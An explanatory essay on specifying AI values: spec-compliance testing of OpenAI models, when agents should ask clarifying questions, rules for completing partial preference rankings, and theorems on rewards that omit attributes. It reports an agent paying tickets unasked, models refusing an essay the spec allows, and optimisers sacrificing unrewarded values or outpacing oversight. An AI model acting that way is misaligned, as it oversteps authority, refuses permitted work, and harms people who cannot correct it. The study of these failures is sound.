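Models from different companies may disagree only because they were given different instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. In the table, "fail" includes answers that the judges found ambiguous.

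| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

If models give very different answers and all of them fail, the specification may be at fault. The OpenAI models all failed nearly five times as often on requests that divided them as on random ones. But on 77% of the requests that divided them, some passed and others failed. Some of those disagreements may have arisen because a model didn't follow the specification, not because the specification had a gap.

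The judges also disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of answers. On the requests where the five OpenAI models differed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection counted as a failure. In one case, the judges split over a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parents' request. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the specification calls for factual accuracy, which it interpreted as ruling out deliberate omissions.

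Some of the specification's principles contradicted each other. When a request had both research and harmful uses, a model that refused broke the instruction to "assume best intentions", and a model that helped broke a safety rule. For other requests, the principles didn't conflict, but the specification didn't distinguish good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed them all, although the user would be better off with the suggestions. An engineer who treated all compliant answers as equal would lose this difference, which would be a value collapse.

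Each company's models tended to favour particular values where the specification left room for interpretation. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok to efficiency. Training had produced these priorities, whether or not anyone at the companies had chosen them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

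OpenAI's 2025 specification and Anthropic's 2023 constitution handled unclear requests differently. Under OpenAI's specification, a model by default assumed good intentions and followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. It could also "politely push back" if a request seemed to go against the user's own interests. Anthropic's constitution was a list of criteria for choosing between two answers, such as which better supports freedom and equality. Training drew criteria from the list at random, with no check that they applied to the case and no order of priority when two conflicted. Later versions of these documents may have different defaults.

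### When every reader makes the same mistake

Judges who all overlook the same value will agree, just as retrained copies of a model agree when they all learn the same shortcut. Suppose the robot's rule is "take the fastest route that crushes no plants". Judges who read the rule literally would all agree that routes B and C comply. The entropy of their judgments would be zero, so it would not indicate that the rule should be rewritten to mention noise. He et al. acknowledge that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee the interpretation that the rule's author intended.

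Zhang and colleagues found a case in which models agreed but seemed to break their specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification included the principle that "no topic is off limits" and a similar example in which the model was supposed to help a tobacco company without moralising. Since the specification also valued factual accuracy, the models may instead have been resolving a conflict between its principles. The judges could detect the problem only because the specification contained relevant text, whereas the robot's rule contains nothing about noise.

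A judge who reads the rule more broadly, asking what a night delivery is for or what neighbours would tolerate, could object to route C even though the rule doesn't mention noise. Telling every judge to read the rule narrowly would make them more consistent by removing this objection. It may therefore be better to let the judges read the rule differently while looking for gaps, and to standardise their approach only after the designer has seen the disputes.

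Consistency still has practical value. If the robot always treats noise as irrelevant, the first complaint reveals the mistake and one change to the rule fixes it. People might take longer to notice a pattern if its interpretation varied from night to night.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking what the user meant can avoid a wrong guess. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays some overdue tickets. It could instead have rejected the request or notified the user. The paper counts the payment as misaligned because nothing in the context supported that reading of "handle" over the others. The agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do.

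An agent that asked about every open detail would be tiresome, however. Decision theorists compare the expected gain from an answer with the cost of getting it. Suppose the robot must choose between A+ and B, and thinks that a plant is equally likely to be worth 1 minute or 3:

1. Without asking, A+ scores −13 or −21, which averages −17. B always scores −16, so the robot takes B.
2. If it asks and learns that w is 1, it takes A+ and scores −13. If it learns that w is 3, it takes B and scores −16. The average is −14.5.
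3. The answer is therefore worth 1.5 minutes on average. The robot should ask if interrupting the designer costs less than that.

A question is worth less when the robot is already fairly sure of the answer.

| Chance that w = 1 | Choice without asking | Average score without asking | Average score with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | −16.0 | −15.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | B | −16.0 | −14.5 | 1.5 |
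| 90% | A+ | −13.8 | −13.3 | 0.5 |

An answer is worth more if the robot can reuse it. At even odds, a single interruption would save an average of 150 minutes over a hundred such deliveries. A question about a detail that wouldn't change the route has no value for this decision, however uncertain the robot is about it.

The rule requires someone to put the designer's attention and the robot's delivery time on the same scale. The averages also depend on the unit of utility, as the largest losses did. Measured in plants, A+ averages −10 and B about −10.7, so the robot would take A+ if it didn't ask.

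Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, more speculatively, that a system's willingness to seek human input could show how well its goals match its designer's. A system has more to lose from being overruled when its goals differ from hers. But they point out that a system could exploit this test by asking only about matters on which it expected her to agree.

### How well agents ask

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they need. Its method, Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows, removes details from long tasks, such as the file to use or the limit to apply. The researchers ran agents on these altered tasks and classed each gap as critical if every attempt failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing.

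The final test has 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. They cover the use of various software tools (MCP-Atlas), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro). In one condition, agents could question a language model that played the user and knew the missing details.

On MCP-Atlas, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the 100 incomplete tasks without asking and 78% when it could ask. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The model had solved all of the complete versions, but only because the researchers selected tasks that it and two other models could solve. Being able to ask therefore recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost.

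The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, gained 21 to 32 points on the same benchmark. Gains on office work were smaller, about 4 to 7 points. On code repair, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79% and asked in only 11% of attempts. Asking helped most when the agents couldn't guess the missing detail. On MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or deadline, Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 41 points. On the few tasks that lacked background context, it solved 92% without asking and gained nothing from asking.

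In tests with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording could be harder to handle than a missing detail. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to confidently assume the wrong thing, while deleting the phrase could make the gap more obvious. This suggests that a short instruction with an obvious gap may be safer than one that sounds complete.

Pu and colleagues also say that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the burden of asking, but they leave combining the two for future work. They did test whether agents respond to that burden. When the instructions said that the user was waiting to answer questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they said that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added roughly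 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for the 124 asked of the executive. The agent seems to have asked mainly its more useful questions when the user was busy.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write reports. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they examined conversations in which three junior researchers rephrased their questions until they got a satisfactory answer. Of 203 final questions, 176 contained information that was missing from the first version. Of these 176, 45% had originally lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer.

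The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and scored the reports against the original questions. They tested two openly available research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools. Removing all three kinds lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark.

The reports were no less well sourced, so a reader could easily miss the problem. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

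Removing only preferences usually had little effect on benchmark scores. Those scores depend on each benchmark's criteria, so they can miss preferences about things the criteria don't cover. The small effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that preferences matter less to users.

The agents asked for clarification in only 0.2% to 18% of runs on the questions with the most information removed. In most runs, they showed no sign of noticing a gap. When they noticed one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports in which the agent noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice gaps mainly when the question is especially unclear, in which case the assumptions may not have caused the loss.

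These rates are hard to compare with those in LHAW, where agents had a tool for asking questions and a simulated user replied. Wen and colleagues did not tell the agents that anything might be missing, and they ended a run when the agent asked a question. GPT-5.4 asked most often, in 18% of runs on one benchmark, where its average score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. Even if all of those runs scored zero, the others would average only about 0.26, so unanswered questions can't explain most of the decline.

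### What an answer cannot settle

The simulated user in LHAW always knew the missing detail, because the researchers had removed it from a complete task. Real users may still be working out what they want, and Wen and colleagues note that people may turn to a research agent before they understand what information they need. If the robot insists on a value for a plant, its designer can give one, but it may not reflect a preference she had before being asked.

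The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% of another group chose it when it was described as leaving 400 people dead.

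A designer might similarly value a plant differently depending on whether the robot asks how long a delay she would accept to save one or how many plants she would give up to save ten minutes. Asking both questions is a simple way to check for this. If her answers conflict, the software should leave A+ and B unranked instead of averaging the two values. It should also let her decline to answer.

A robot also can't work out the value of asking about something its formula leaves out. Suppose roadworks close route B, and the designer has said that a plant is worth 2 minutes. A+ then scores −17 and C scores −16. The formula has no term for noise, so the robot takes C and sees no reason to ask. If waking the household is actually as bad as a 10-minute delay, C should score −26, which is 9 minutes worse than A+.

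Now suppose the formula includes noise, and the robot thinks that waking the household is equally likely to be as bad as a 10-minute delay or not to matter at all. C then averages −21, so the robot takes A+, which scores −17, unless it asks. If it asks, it will score −16 or −17 depending on the answer. That averages −16.5, so the question is worth half a minute. With noise in the formula, the robot chooses the quieter route even if the designer is too busy to reply.

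Open questions can reveal values missing from the formula. The robot could ask what else matters about a route, although a designer who has never thought about noise may not mention it. A trial delivery on route C while the household is awake might work better, because the designer would hear the noise before anyone loses sleep.

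## Completing a partial ranking by rule

A designer can't answer every question, and some software won't run until every pair of options has a ranking. A rule can then supply the missing judgements.

### A completion always exists

The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every consistent partial ranking has a completion. His theorem covers rankings without ties, and later work extended it to rankings with ties. For a finite list of options, the method is simple:

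1. Pick two options, x and y, that are still unranked.
2. Declare x better than y.
3. Add everything that follows. Any option at least as good as x is now better than any option that y is at least as good as.
4. Repeat until no pair is unranked.

Step 2 could cause a contradiction only if y were already at least as good as x, but then the pair would already be ranked. In the robot example, someone might begin by declaring B better than A+. B is then better than A too, and C can go anywhere in the order. If the designer has said only that A+ is better than A, the method can produce 12 of the 24 strict orders of the four routes.

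The theorem gives no reason to prefer one of the 12 completions. Step 2 works equally well with x and y swapped, so for every unranked pair, some completions rank one option higher and some the other. The only judgement common to all 12 is the one the designer made.

### Placing options as high or as low as possible

Hamadi and Kaci (2019), in *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, needed one particular completion. They were studying the software that assigned French school-leavers to university courses, which 788,000 people used in 2015. Applicants had to put up to 24 courses in strict order. Hamadi and Kaci proposed letting them leave some courses unranked, but the matching procedure would still need to know which courses came first, second and so on. They describe two rules:

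- Highest placement, which they call optimistic reasoning, puts every option that nothing else beats at the top. It then removes those options and repeats the step for the next level down.
- Lowest placement, or pessimistic reasoning, puts every option that beats nothing at the bottom. It then removes those options and works upwards.

Each rule gives exactly one ranking. Nothing beats A+, B or C, so highest placement makes them equal and puts A below them. A, B and C don't beat anything, so lowest placement makes them equal and puts A+ above them.

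The rules can differ more on longer lists. An applicant might prefer law to history and, separately, physics to chemistry and chemistry to biology, which has the same form as one of Hamadi and Kaci's examples. Highest placement puts law level with physics, and lowest placement puts it level with chemistry. If the applicant had said that law and physics were equal, lowest placement would have put both at the top. Highest placement gives the same ranking either way, so its result doesn't show whether she called the two courses equal or never compared them.

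Hamadi and Kaci match each rule to a way of expressing preferences. Highest placement suits people who list what they reject, on the principle that "what is not excluded is desired". Lowest placement suits people who list what they want, because an option ranks high only if they asked for it. Hamadi and Kaci chose highest placement for admissions, since the software should try an applicant's favourites first. Neither principle clearly fits the robot, because "A+ is better than A" could be praise for A+ or criticism of A.

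The choice can hurt the applicant. Suppose two courses have one place each. One applicant ranks the first course highest, another ranks the second highest, and a third prefers both to a fallback but hasn't ranked them against each other. Under Hamadi and Kaci's scheme, the third applicant gets the fallback, because people with a single first choice have priority over people with two. They justify this by saying that indifference and incomparability both reflect weak preference. But an applicant who is undecided in January may care a great deal by June which course they get. Hamadi and Kaci also suggest offering such applicants both courses when there is room, so that the applicants can decide later.

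### Centring each chain on zero

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule that assigns utilities in *Toy model piece #1* (2019). In the simplest case, the options form separate chains. Every pair within a chain has a ranking, and no pair from different chains does. In a chain with n steps, the option k steps from the bottom gets

U = 2k − n

The four options in a three-step chain therefore get −3, −1, 1 and 3, and an option that nobody has compared with anything gets 0. A and A+ form a one-step chain, so A+ gets 1 and A gets −1, while B and C get 0. A majority vote among the 12 strict completions gives the same order, since A+ is above B in eight of them, B is above A in eight, and B is above C in six.

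For partial rankings in general, not just those made up of chains, Armstrong groups options that are connected, directly or indirectly, by comparisons. Within each group, he chooses the utilities that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between neighbours. The utilities must respect the stated order and average zero, and the gaps must add up to twice the number of links.

Suppose P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than S, while T lies somewhere between P and S. This group has five links. The method scores P at 2.5, Q at 0.83, T at 0, R at −0.83 and S at −2.5. This places T between Q and R, although nobody compared T with either.

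Armstrong also considers circular preferences, such as those of a person who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as one goes clockwise along the coast. His method merges everything in the circle into one point, which ranks all the cities as equally nice. The result is consistent, but the person never said that any two cities were equal.

### Priorities and weights

The rules so far use only the designer's comparisons, not minutes or plants. Lexical priority ranks routes by one of these features and uses the other only to break ties. If plants come first, B and C tie at the top, followed by A+ and then A. If time comes first, A+ is best, then A, with B and C tied at the bottom. Both orders are consistent with the designer's statements, but they disagree on every comparison between a fast route and a slow one. They also imply extreme trade-offs. With plants first, the robot would drive for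 an extra hour to save one plant, and with time first, it would crush a hundred plants to save one second.

A fixed weight avoids these extremes, and the order of the routes then depends on where w falls relative to the crossing points of 1.5 and 1.75. A programmer who thinks w lies between 0.5 and 2.5 might use the midpoint, 1.5. Route A then scores −(10 + 4 × 1.5) = −16, the same as B. The objective now treats the two routes as exactly equal, although the programmer was only unsure which was better.

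The midpoint also depends on how the programmer expresses the range. The same range in plants per minute runs from 0.4 to 2, with a midpoint of 1.2. That makes a plant worth about 0.83 minutes, which puts A above B. (Choosing the route with the smallest possible loss uses the whole range, so it doesn't require a single weight.)

### The judgements each rule adds

The table shows how each rule extends the single judgement that A+ is better than A. The third and fourth columns contain only what the rules added.

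| Rule | Complete ranking | Ties added | Preferences added | Fixed weights with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest placement | A+ = B = C > A | A+ = B, A+ = C, B = C | B > A, C > A | w = 1.75 |
| Lowest placement | A+ > A = B = C | A = B, A = C, B = C | A+ > B, A+ > C | w = 1.5 |
| Centred chains | A+ > B = C > A | B = C | A+ > B, A+ > C, B > A, C > A | w between 1.5 and 1.75 |
| Lexical, plants first | B = C > A+ > A | B = C | B > A+, C > A+, B > A, C > A | w above 1.75 |
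| Lexical, time first | A+ > A > B = C | B = C | A+ > B, A+ > C, A > B, A > C | w below 1.5 |

Every rule adds five judgements to the designer's one. The five rankings are all different, and they are the same five that the robot's formula produces as w varies. A rule can therefore imply how many seconds a plant is worth even if it doesn't refer to plants. Highest placement ranks the routes as if a plant were worth exactly 105 seconds, and lowest placement as if it were worth exactly 90. A designer who finds a rule too abstract to judge could work out the value it implies and decide whether she accepts it.

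All five rules make B and C equal, which is a value collapse if the designer cares about noise.

### Armstrong's larger programme

Armstrong's rule was part of a plan to combine one person's partial preferences into a single utility function for an AI system. The plan starts with short hypothetical questions. Each answer becomes a partial preference, weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The next steps are to extend these preferences to all possible outcomes and add them together. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

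He gives two main reasons for wanting a complete utility function. First, a system that can modify itself would probably keep a utility function unchanged, while other kinds of preferences might drift until they settled into a form nobody had chosen. Second, utility functions are easier to transfer between agents or situations. The first reason matters less for a delivery robot that can't rewrite its own software.

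In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong argues that incomplete accounts of a person's values can't guide an AI. He also thinks that elegant complete theories, such as judging everything by pleasure, ignore much of what people care about. He aims instead for an "adequate" result, which has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values.
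- Any value that she holds strongly has a strong influence on the result, unless her other values point strongly the other way.

This standard allows arbitrary choices. When a reader asked Armstrong to justify the many details of his construction, he replied that not all of them had deep philosophical justifications. The standard can rule out a bad completion, but it often doesn't determine which of the others to use. None of the five rankings of the routes would be a disaster. If the designer cares strongly about quiet, the tie between B and C violates the second condition, but nobody can check this until she says that she does.

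In the same essay, Armstrong fills some gaps by predicting what the person would come to think. For example, someone with no view on liposuction might oppose it if she first hears that "lazy people can cheat", but accept it if she first hears that "efficient people can optimise". He would average the weight she might give the issue over possible futures in which she forms a view without undue influence from the AI. Unlike the placement rules, this method uses evidence about the person. But the average depends on which futures count as free of undue influence, and he says this still has to be defined.

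### Why Armstrong replaced his first construction

*Toy model piece #1* now carries a notice that its model is obsolete. In *Toy model piece #4* (2019), Armstrong explains that his earlier definition of a partial preference allowed too many kinds of structure and needed a complicated procedure to turn them into utilities. His new definition pairs each better outcome with one worse outcome that differs from it in a single respect. "One more person is better", for example, pairs each world with the same world minus one person. The pairs link into chains, and the definition fixes differences in utility only within a chain.

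For the robot, the definition pairs A+ with A and leaves out B and C. A reader asked how the definition could handle a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since each option can have only one partner. Armstrong replied that he would split this into two preferences, which then have to be combined.

*Toy model piece #5* (2019) shows that his earlier method combined partial preferences incorrectly. That method gave every outcome a utility under each partial preference, with zero for outcomes the preference didn't mention, and added the results. In an example with the same structure as his counterexample, a person makes five statements of equal weight: tea is better than coffee, tea is better than milk, and coffee is better than each of milk, juice and water. For each statement, the old method gives half a point to the better drink and takes half a point from the worse one.

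| Drink | Old method: add the points | New method: fit the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0.67 |
| Coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | −1 | −0.67 |
| Juice | −0.5 | −1 |
| Water | −0.5 | −1 |

The old method ranks tea and coffee as equal, although the person said tea is better. If she also said coffee is better than lemonade, coffee would rank above tea, because it gains points from being compared with more drinks.

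The new method gives each statement a target for the utility gap between the two drinks, here one unit, and chooses the utilities that minimize the sum of squared errors from those targets. If tea is one unit above coffee and coffee is one unit above milk, tea has to be two units above milk, but the target for that gap is also one. The method therefore puts tea 1.33 units above milk. This restores the stated order, but it also ranks milk above juice and water, which she never compared with milk.

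The new method doesn't help with options that no comparison connects. It gives every unconnected group the same average utility, so it ranks the four routes in the same order as before.

*Categorial preferences and utility functions* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's first post, counts the numbers such a convention has to set. Even if a person has said exactly how strongly she holds each preference, every unconnected group after the first leaves one number free. The routes form three groups, A with A+, B alone and C alone, so two numbers are free, corresponding to the value of a plant and the value of a quiet delivery. Giving the groups equal averages sets the value of a plant to 1.625 minutes and the value of a quiet delivery to zero.

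### Symmetry as a justification

If swapping two options leaves everything the designer said unchanged, a rule that uses only her statements must either tie them or order them arbitrarily. This is the case for B and C. When a reader asked Armstrong why unconnected groups should have equal averages, he similarly answered that he had no information to tell the groups apart. That is a good reason not to favour either group, but it doesn't show that they are equally good.

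Giving separate chains equal averages can also produce plainly wrong results. In the comments on *Toy model piece #1*, a reader described a person who prefers more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and prefers a country with a good safety net when she lives in extreme poverty. These preferences concern different worlds, so they form separate chains with the same average. Poverty with a safety net then gets 1 and ranks above a world where everyone's needs are met but people have little connection, which gets −1.

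Armstrong replied that adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met, would correct this, and that each partial preference is only a piece of the whole. This works here because the mistake is obvious. But the designer may not notice that she needs to add a judgement about noise on a delivery route.

Armstrong's own worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), had the same problem. An imaginary robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. It prefers that objects not move along the belt, but has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one elsewhere. Equal averages therefore gave some belt positions positive values, although intuitively none should be positive. Armstrong expected readers to find the values "ugly and unjustified". He removed them by giving the robot a further preference that only preferences about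 the sorting bins should count. A designer could do the same only after noticing the odd values.

Symmetry can also mean having no bias towards the top or the bottom. If the designer had said the opposite, that A is better than A+, an unbiased rule would reverse its whole ranking. Centring does this, with A at 1, B and C at 0 and A+ at −1. Highest placement doesn't, because it would put A, B and C together above A+, which is the reverse of the ranking that lowest placement, not highest placement, produced from the original statement. Of the three rules that use only her comparisons, centring therefore has the best claim to neutrality.

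### Adding irrelevant options

Suppose the map gains a slower version of route A that takes 11 minutes and also crushes four plants. Nobody would choose it, and it provides no information about how A compares with B. The table shows which of A and B each rule ranks higher as such routes are added.

| Rule | Original four routes | One slower version of A | Two slower versions of A |
|---|---|---|---|
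| Highest placement | B | B | B |
| Lowest placement | tie | A | A |
| Centred chains | B | tie | A |
| Lexical, plants first | B | B | B |
| Lexical, time first | A | A | A |
| Fixed weight, w = 1.6 | B | B | B |

Adding two useless routes is enough to reverse the order of A and B under centring. These routes don't change the order under highest placement, but routes added at the top can. If the map gains an eight-minute version of A+, A+ drops to the second level, and B, which was equal to it, now ranks above it.

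A commenter on Armstrong's first post, who also wrote *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, raised this problem with an example of two chains. In one, A, B, C and D (outcomes, not the robot's routes) get −3, −1, 1 and 3. In the other, X, Y and Z get −2, 0 and 2, so D ranks above Z. The commenter then adds two very slightly worse copies of X that differ from it by the position of one atom. The second chain now has five members, so Z rises to 4 and ranks above D, which is still at 3.

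Armstrong replied that such tiny differences belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight, which would leave D above Z. But this requires the main preference to treat the copies as equal to X. If it leaves them out, they get zero, which puts them level with Y. The completion rule therefore can't work without an equivalence rule already in place. The reply also doesn't help with the slower versions of A, because the designer does think a minute matters.

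Voting theorists call full stability of this kind the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The paper *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) also describes a weaker condition, under which two elections with the same votes on a pair of candidates can't produce opposite strict results for that pair. Applied to the routes, this condition would let extra options create or break a tie between A and B but never reverse their order. Centring fails even this condition, and so does highest placement. If the map has one faster version of A+, highest placement puts B above A+. If the map then gains two faster versions of B, it puts A+ above B. Lowest placement fails in the same way with slower versions.

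No rule that uses only the designer's comparisons can satisfy both symmetry and full stability. The proof takes three steps:

1. If she has made no comparisons at all, symmetry requires every option to tie.
2. Stability requires the rule to treat an unranked pair in the same way whatever she has said about other pairs. Every unranked pair must therefore tie.
3. A then ties with B, and B ties with A+, so A ties with A+. But she said that A+ is better than A.

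Lexical priority and fixed weights avoid this result because they compare routes by their features, so adding a route never changes how two others rank. But someone has to choose a priority or a weight that the designer never gave.

*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* argues that some departures from full independence are reasonable. A departure could be reasonable here if the number of comparisons carries information. An option that a person has spontaneously preferred to ten others may well be better than one she has never mentioned. The departure isn't reasonable if software generated the extra options, since a program can list any number of slower routes.

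### Undoing a completion

A rule does less harm if the designer can later replace its judgements with her own. The software therefore needs a record of which judgements came from her, because the completed ranking doesn't show this. Highest placement, for example, gives the same ranking of the routes whether she said only that A+ is better than A or also that B is better than A.

With such a record, the software can discard the added judgements and apply the rule again whenever she makes a new one. But the new judgement can have side effects. Suppose she decides that quiet matters and says that B is better than C. Under centring, B and C now form their own chain, so B rises to 1 and C falls to −1. B is now level with A+, which used to rank above it, so her judgement about noise has changed how the robot trades time against plants. Highest and lowest placement now give the same ranking, with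 A+ and B tied above A and C.

The formula handles the change better because subtracting a penalty for waking the household lowers C and leaves the order of A, A+ and B unchanged. The programmer can also revise w later without losing the noise term. These are good reasons to complete a ranking feature by feature where the features are known, and to label each weight as the designer's or as a default.

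A record can't undo the robot's past actions. If a default weight sends the robot along A+ tonight, the designer can change the weight tomorrow, but the robot will already have crushed the four plants.

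## How unmentioned and averaged values lose their influence

The completion rules, including a fixed weight on plants, all left routes B and C tied. The tie may do no harm, since the robot may happen to take the quiet route. But an attribute missing from the formula has a weight of zero, so any gain in something else outweighs it, and the robot would wake the household to save one second.

A value can also lose its influence through averaging. People may care about noise and show it in their comparisons, but if the data don't record who they are or whether anyone was at home, training merges their answers into a single score.

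### Trading away an omitted attribute

The harm from an omission depends on what the robot can gain by sacrificing the missing value. Suppose the robot has an adjustable motor. At the normal setting, route B takes 16 minutes, and the noise bothers the designer as much as a quarter-minute delay. Each minute the robot saves by running the motor faster doubles the noise, which its formula leaves out.

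| Minutes saved | Score under the robot's formula | Cost of the noise | Utility to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 | 0.25 | −16.25 |
| 2 | −14 | 1 | −15 |
| 4 | −12 | 4 | −16 |
| 6 | −10 | 16 | −26 |
| 8 | −8 | 64 | −72 |

The designer benefits at first and does best with about two and a half minutes saved. Beyond that point she loses more and more, while the robot's score keeps improving.

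*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this pattern in general. In its model, the world has L attributes, such as speed and quiet, and a person's utility rises with each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so once those run out, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lower limit. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as possible.

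If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower limit. If quiet were still above its limit, the robot could raise its reward by giving up a little more quiet and using the freed resources for a little more speed.

That isn't always bad for the person, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a further theorem about when it is. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink forever without making the state infeasible or pushing utility below u. Then, for every incomplete reward and every u, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to u or above.

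The motor meets the compactness condition because each extra minute saved takes away more quiet than the last. If the noise from each minute saved were only as bad for the designer as losing half a minute, she would gain from every minute and the robot could never save too many. The outcome also depends on the lower limit on quiet. If the motor's noise at its loudest is as bad for her as losing 4 minutes, the robot stops there and leaves her slightly better off than at the start. If it is as bad as losing 64, she ends at −72.

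Their example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), whose squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its reward covers only revenue and engagement. As it increases those two, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is less than it started with.

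Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of their theorem, but the loss here is limited because the system has no reason to push diversity below zero. Doing so would increase the square of diversity and use up resources. The loss can be unlimited only if sacrificing the omitted attribute always frees something useful.

The result therefore depends heavily on competition between attributes. The colour of the gate on route B is also missing from the robot's formula, but the robot gains nothing by changing it. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the reward and that the robot never stops optimising. A robot that chooses once among four routes can wake one household, and a faster processor would not increase that harm.

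### Holding things constant or revising the reward

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If its reward equals the person's utility with those attributes held fixed, any increase in reward is an equal increase in utility. For example, a robot that may not run its motor any louder has to save time in other ways. This remedy is difficult because the robot must hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

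The other remedy is to let the person replace the reward, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of quiet for a tiny gain in speed before the first check, so the safest course would be to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only as far as this frees resources for the rewarded ones.

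With such a robot, the person should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility from one more unit of resource. Small enough steps then always help. In the motor example, speed has a higher sensitivity than quiet until the robot has saved about two and a half minutes. The designer should then stop the robot or change the reward. To do this, she has to notice when that point is reached, and the robot has to move slowly compared with her checks and not interfere with her ability to make them. A designer who is never there at night may not notice in time.

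Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If the person always rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best feasible state. This assumes diminishing returns and requires everything that each remedy requires on its own.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

Listing every attribute doesn't remove the danger, because a reward might include them all and still get the trade-offs wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's (2026) objection that the earlier model considers only rewards with missing attributes.

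Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, from any starting point and with any method of optimisation. It is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends at η or below. They then consider an agent that values every attribute people value but may weigh them differently. If the attributes are bounded, such an agent can have an η-catastrophic value function exactly when people value some point on the Pareto front at η or less. In one of their examples, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

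The theorem also shows how much mentioning an attribute helps. If noise counts at all, B dominates C because it is equally fast, equally gentle on plants and quieter. The front then contains only A+ and B, so the robot can do no worse than whichever of those the designer likes less. This protection disappears if C is one second faster than B, because C is then on the front and a formula with too small a penalty for noise will rank C above B.

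Two further theorems concern agents that agree with people about nearly every state of the world:

- In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, one wrong score is enough for catastrophe. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but gives the crash a 1 will cause the crash.
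- In a continuous world, a catastrophic value function exists however small the permitted disagreement. It can follow human values almost everywhere and have a thin spike at the worst state.

The finite case is less worrying if people consider several states perfect. If they assign at least three different levels of value and consider n states perfect, a catastrophic value function must be wrong about at least n + 1 states.

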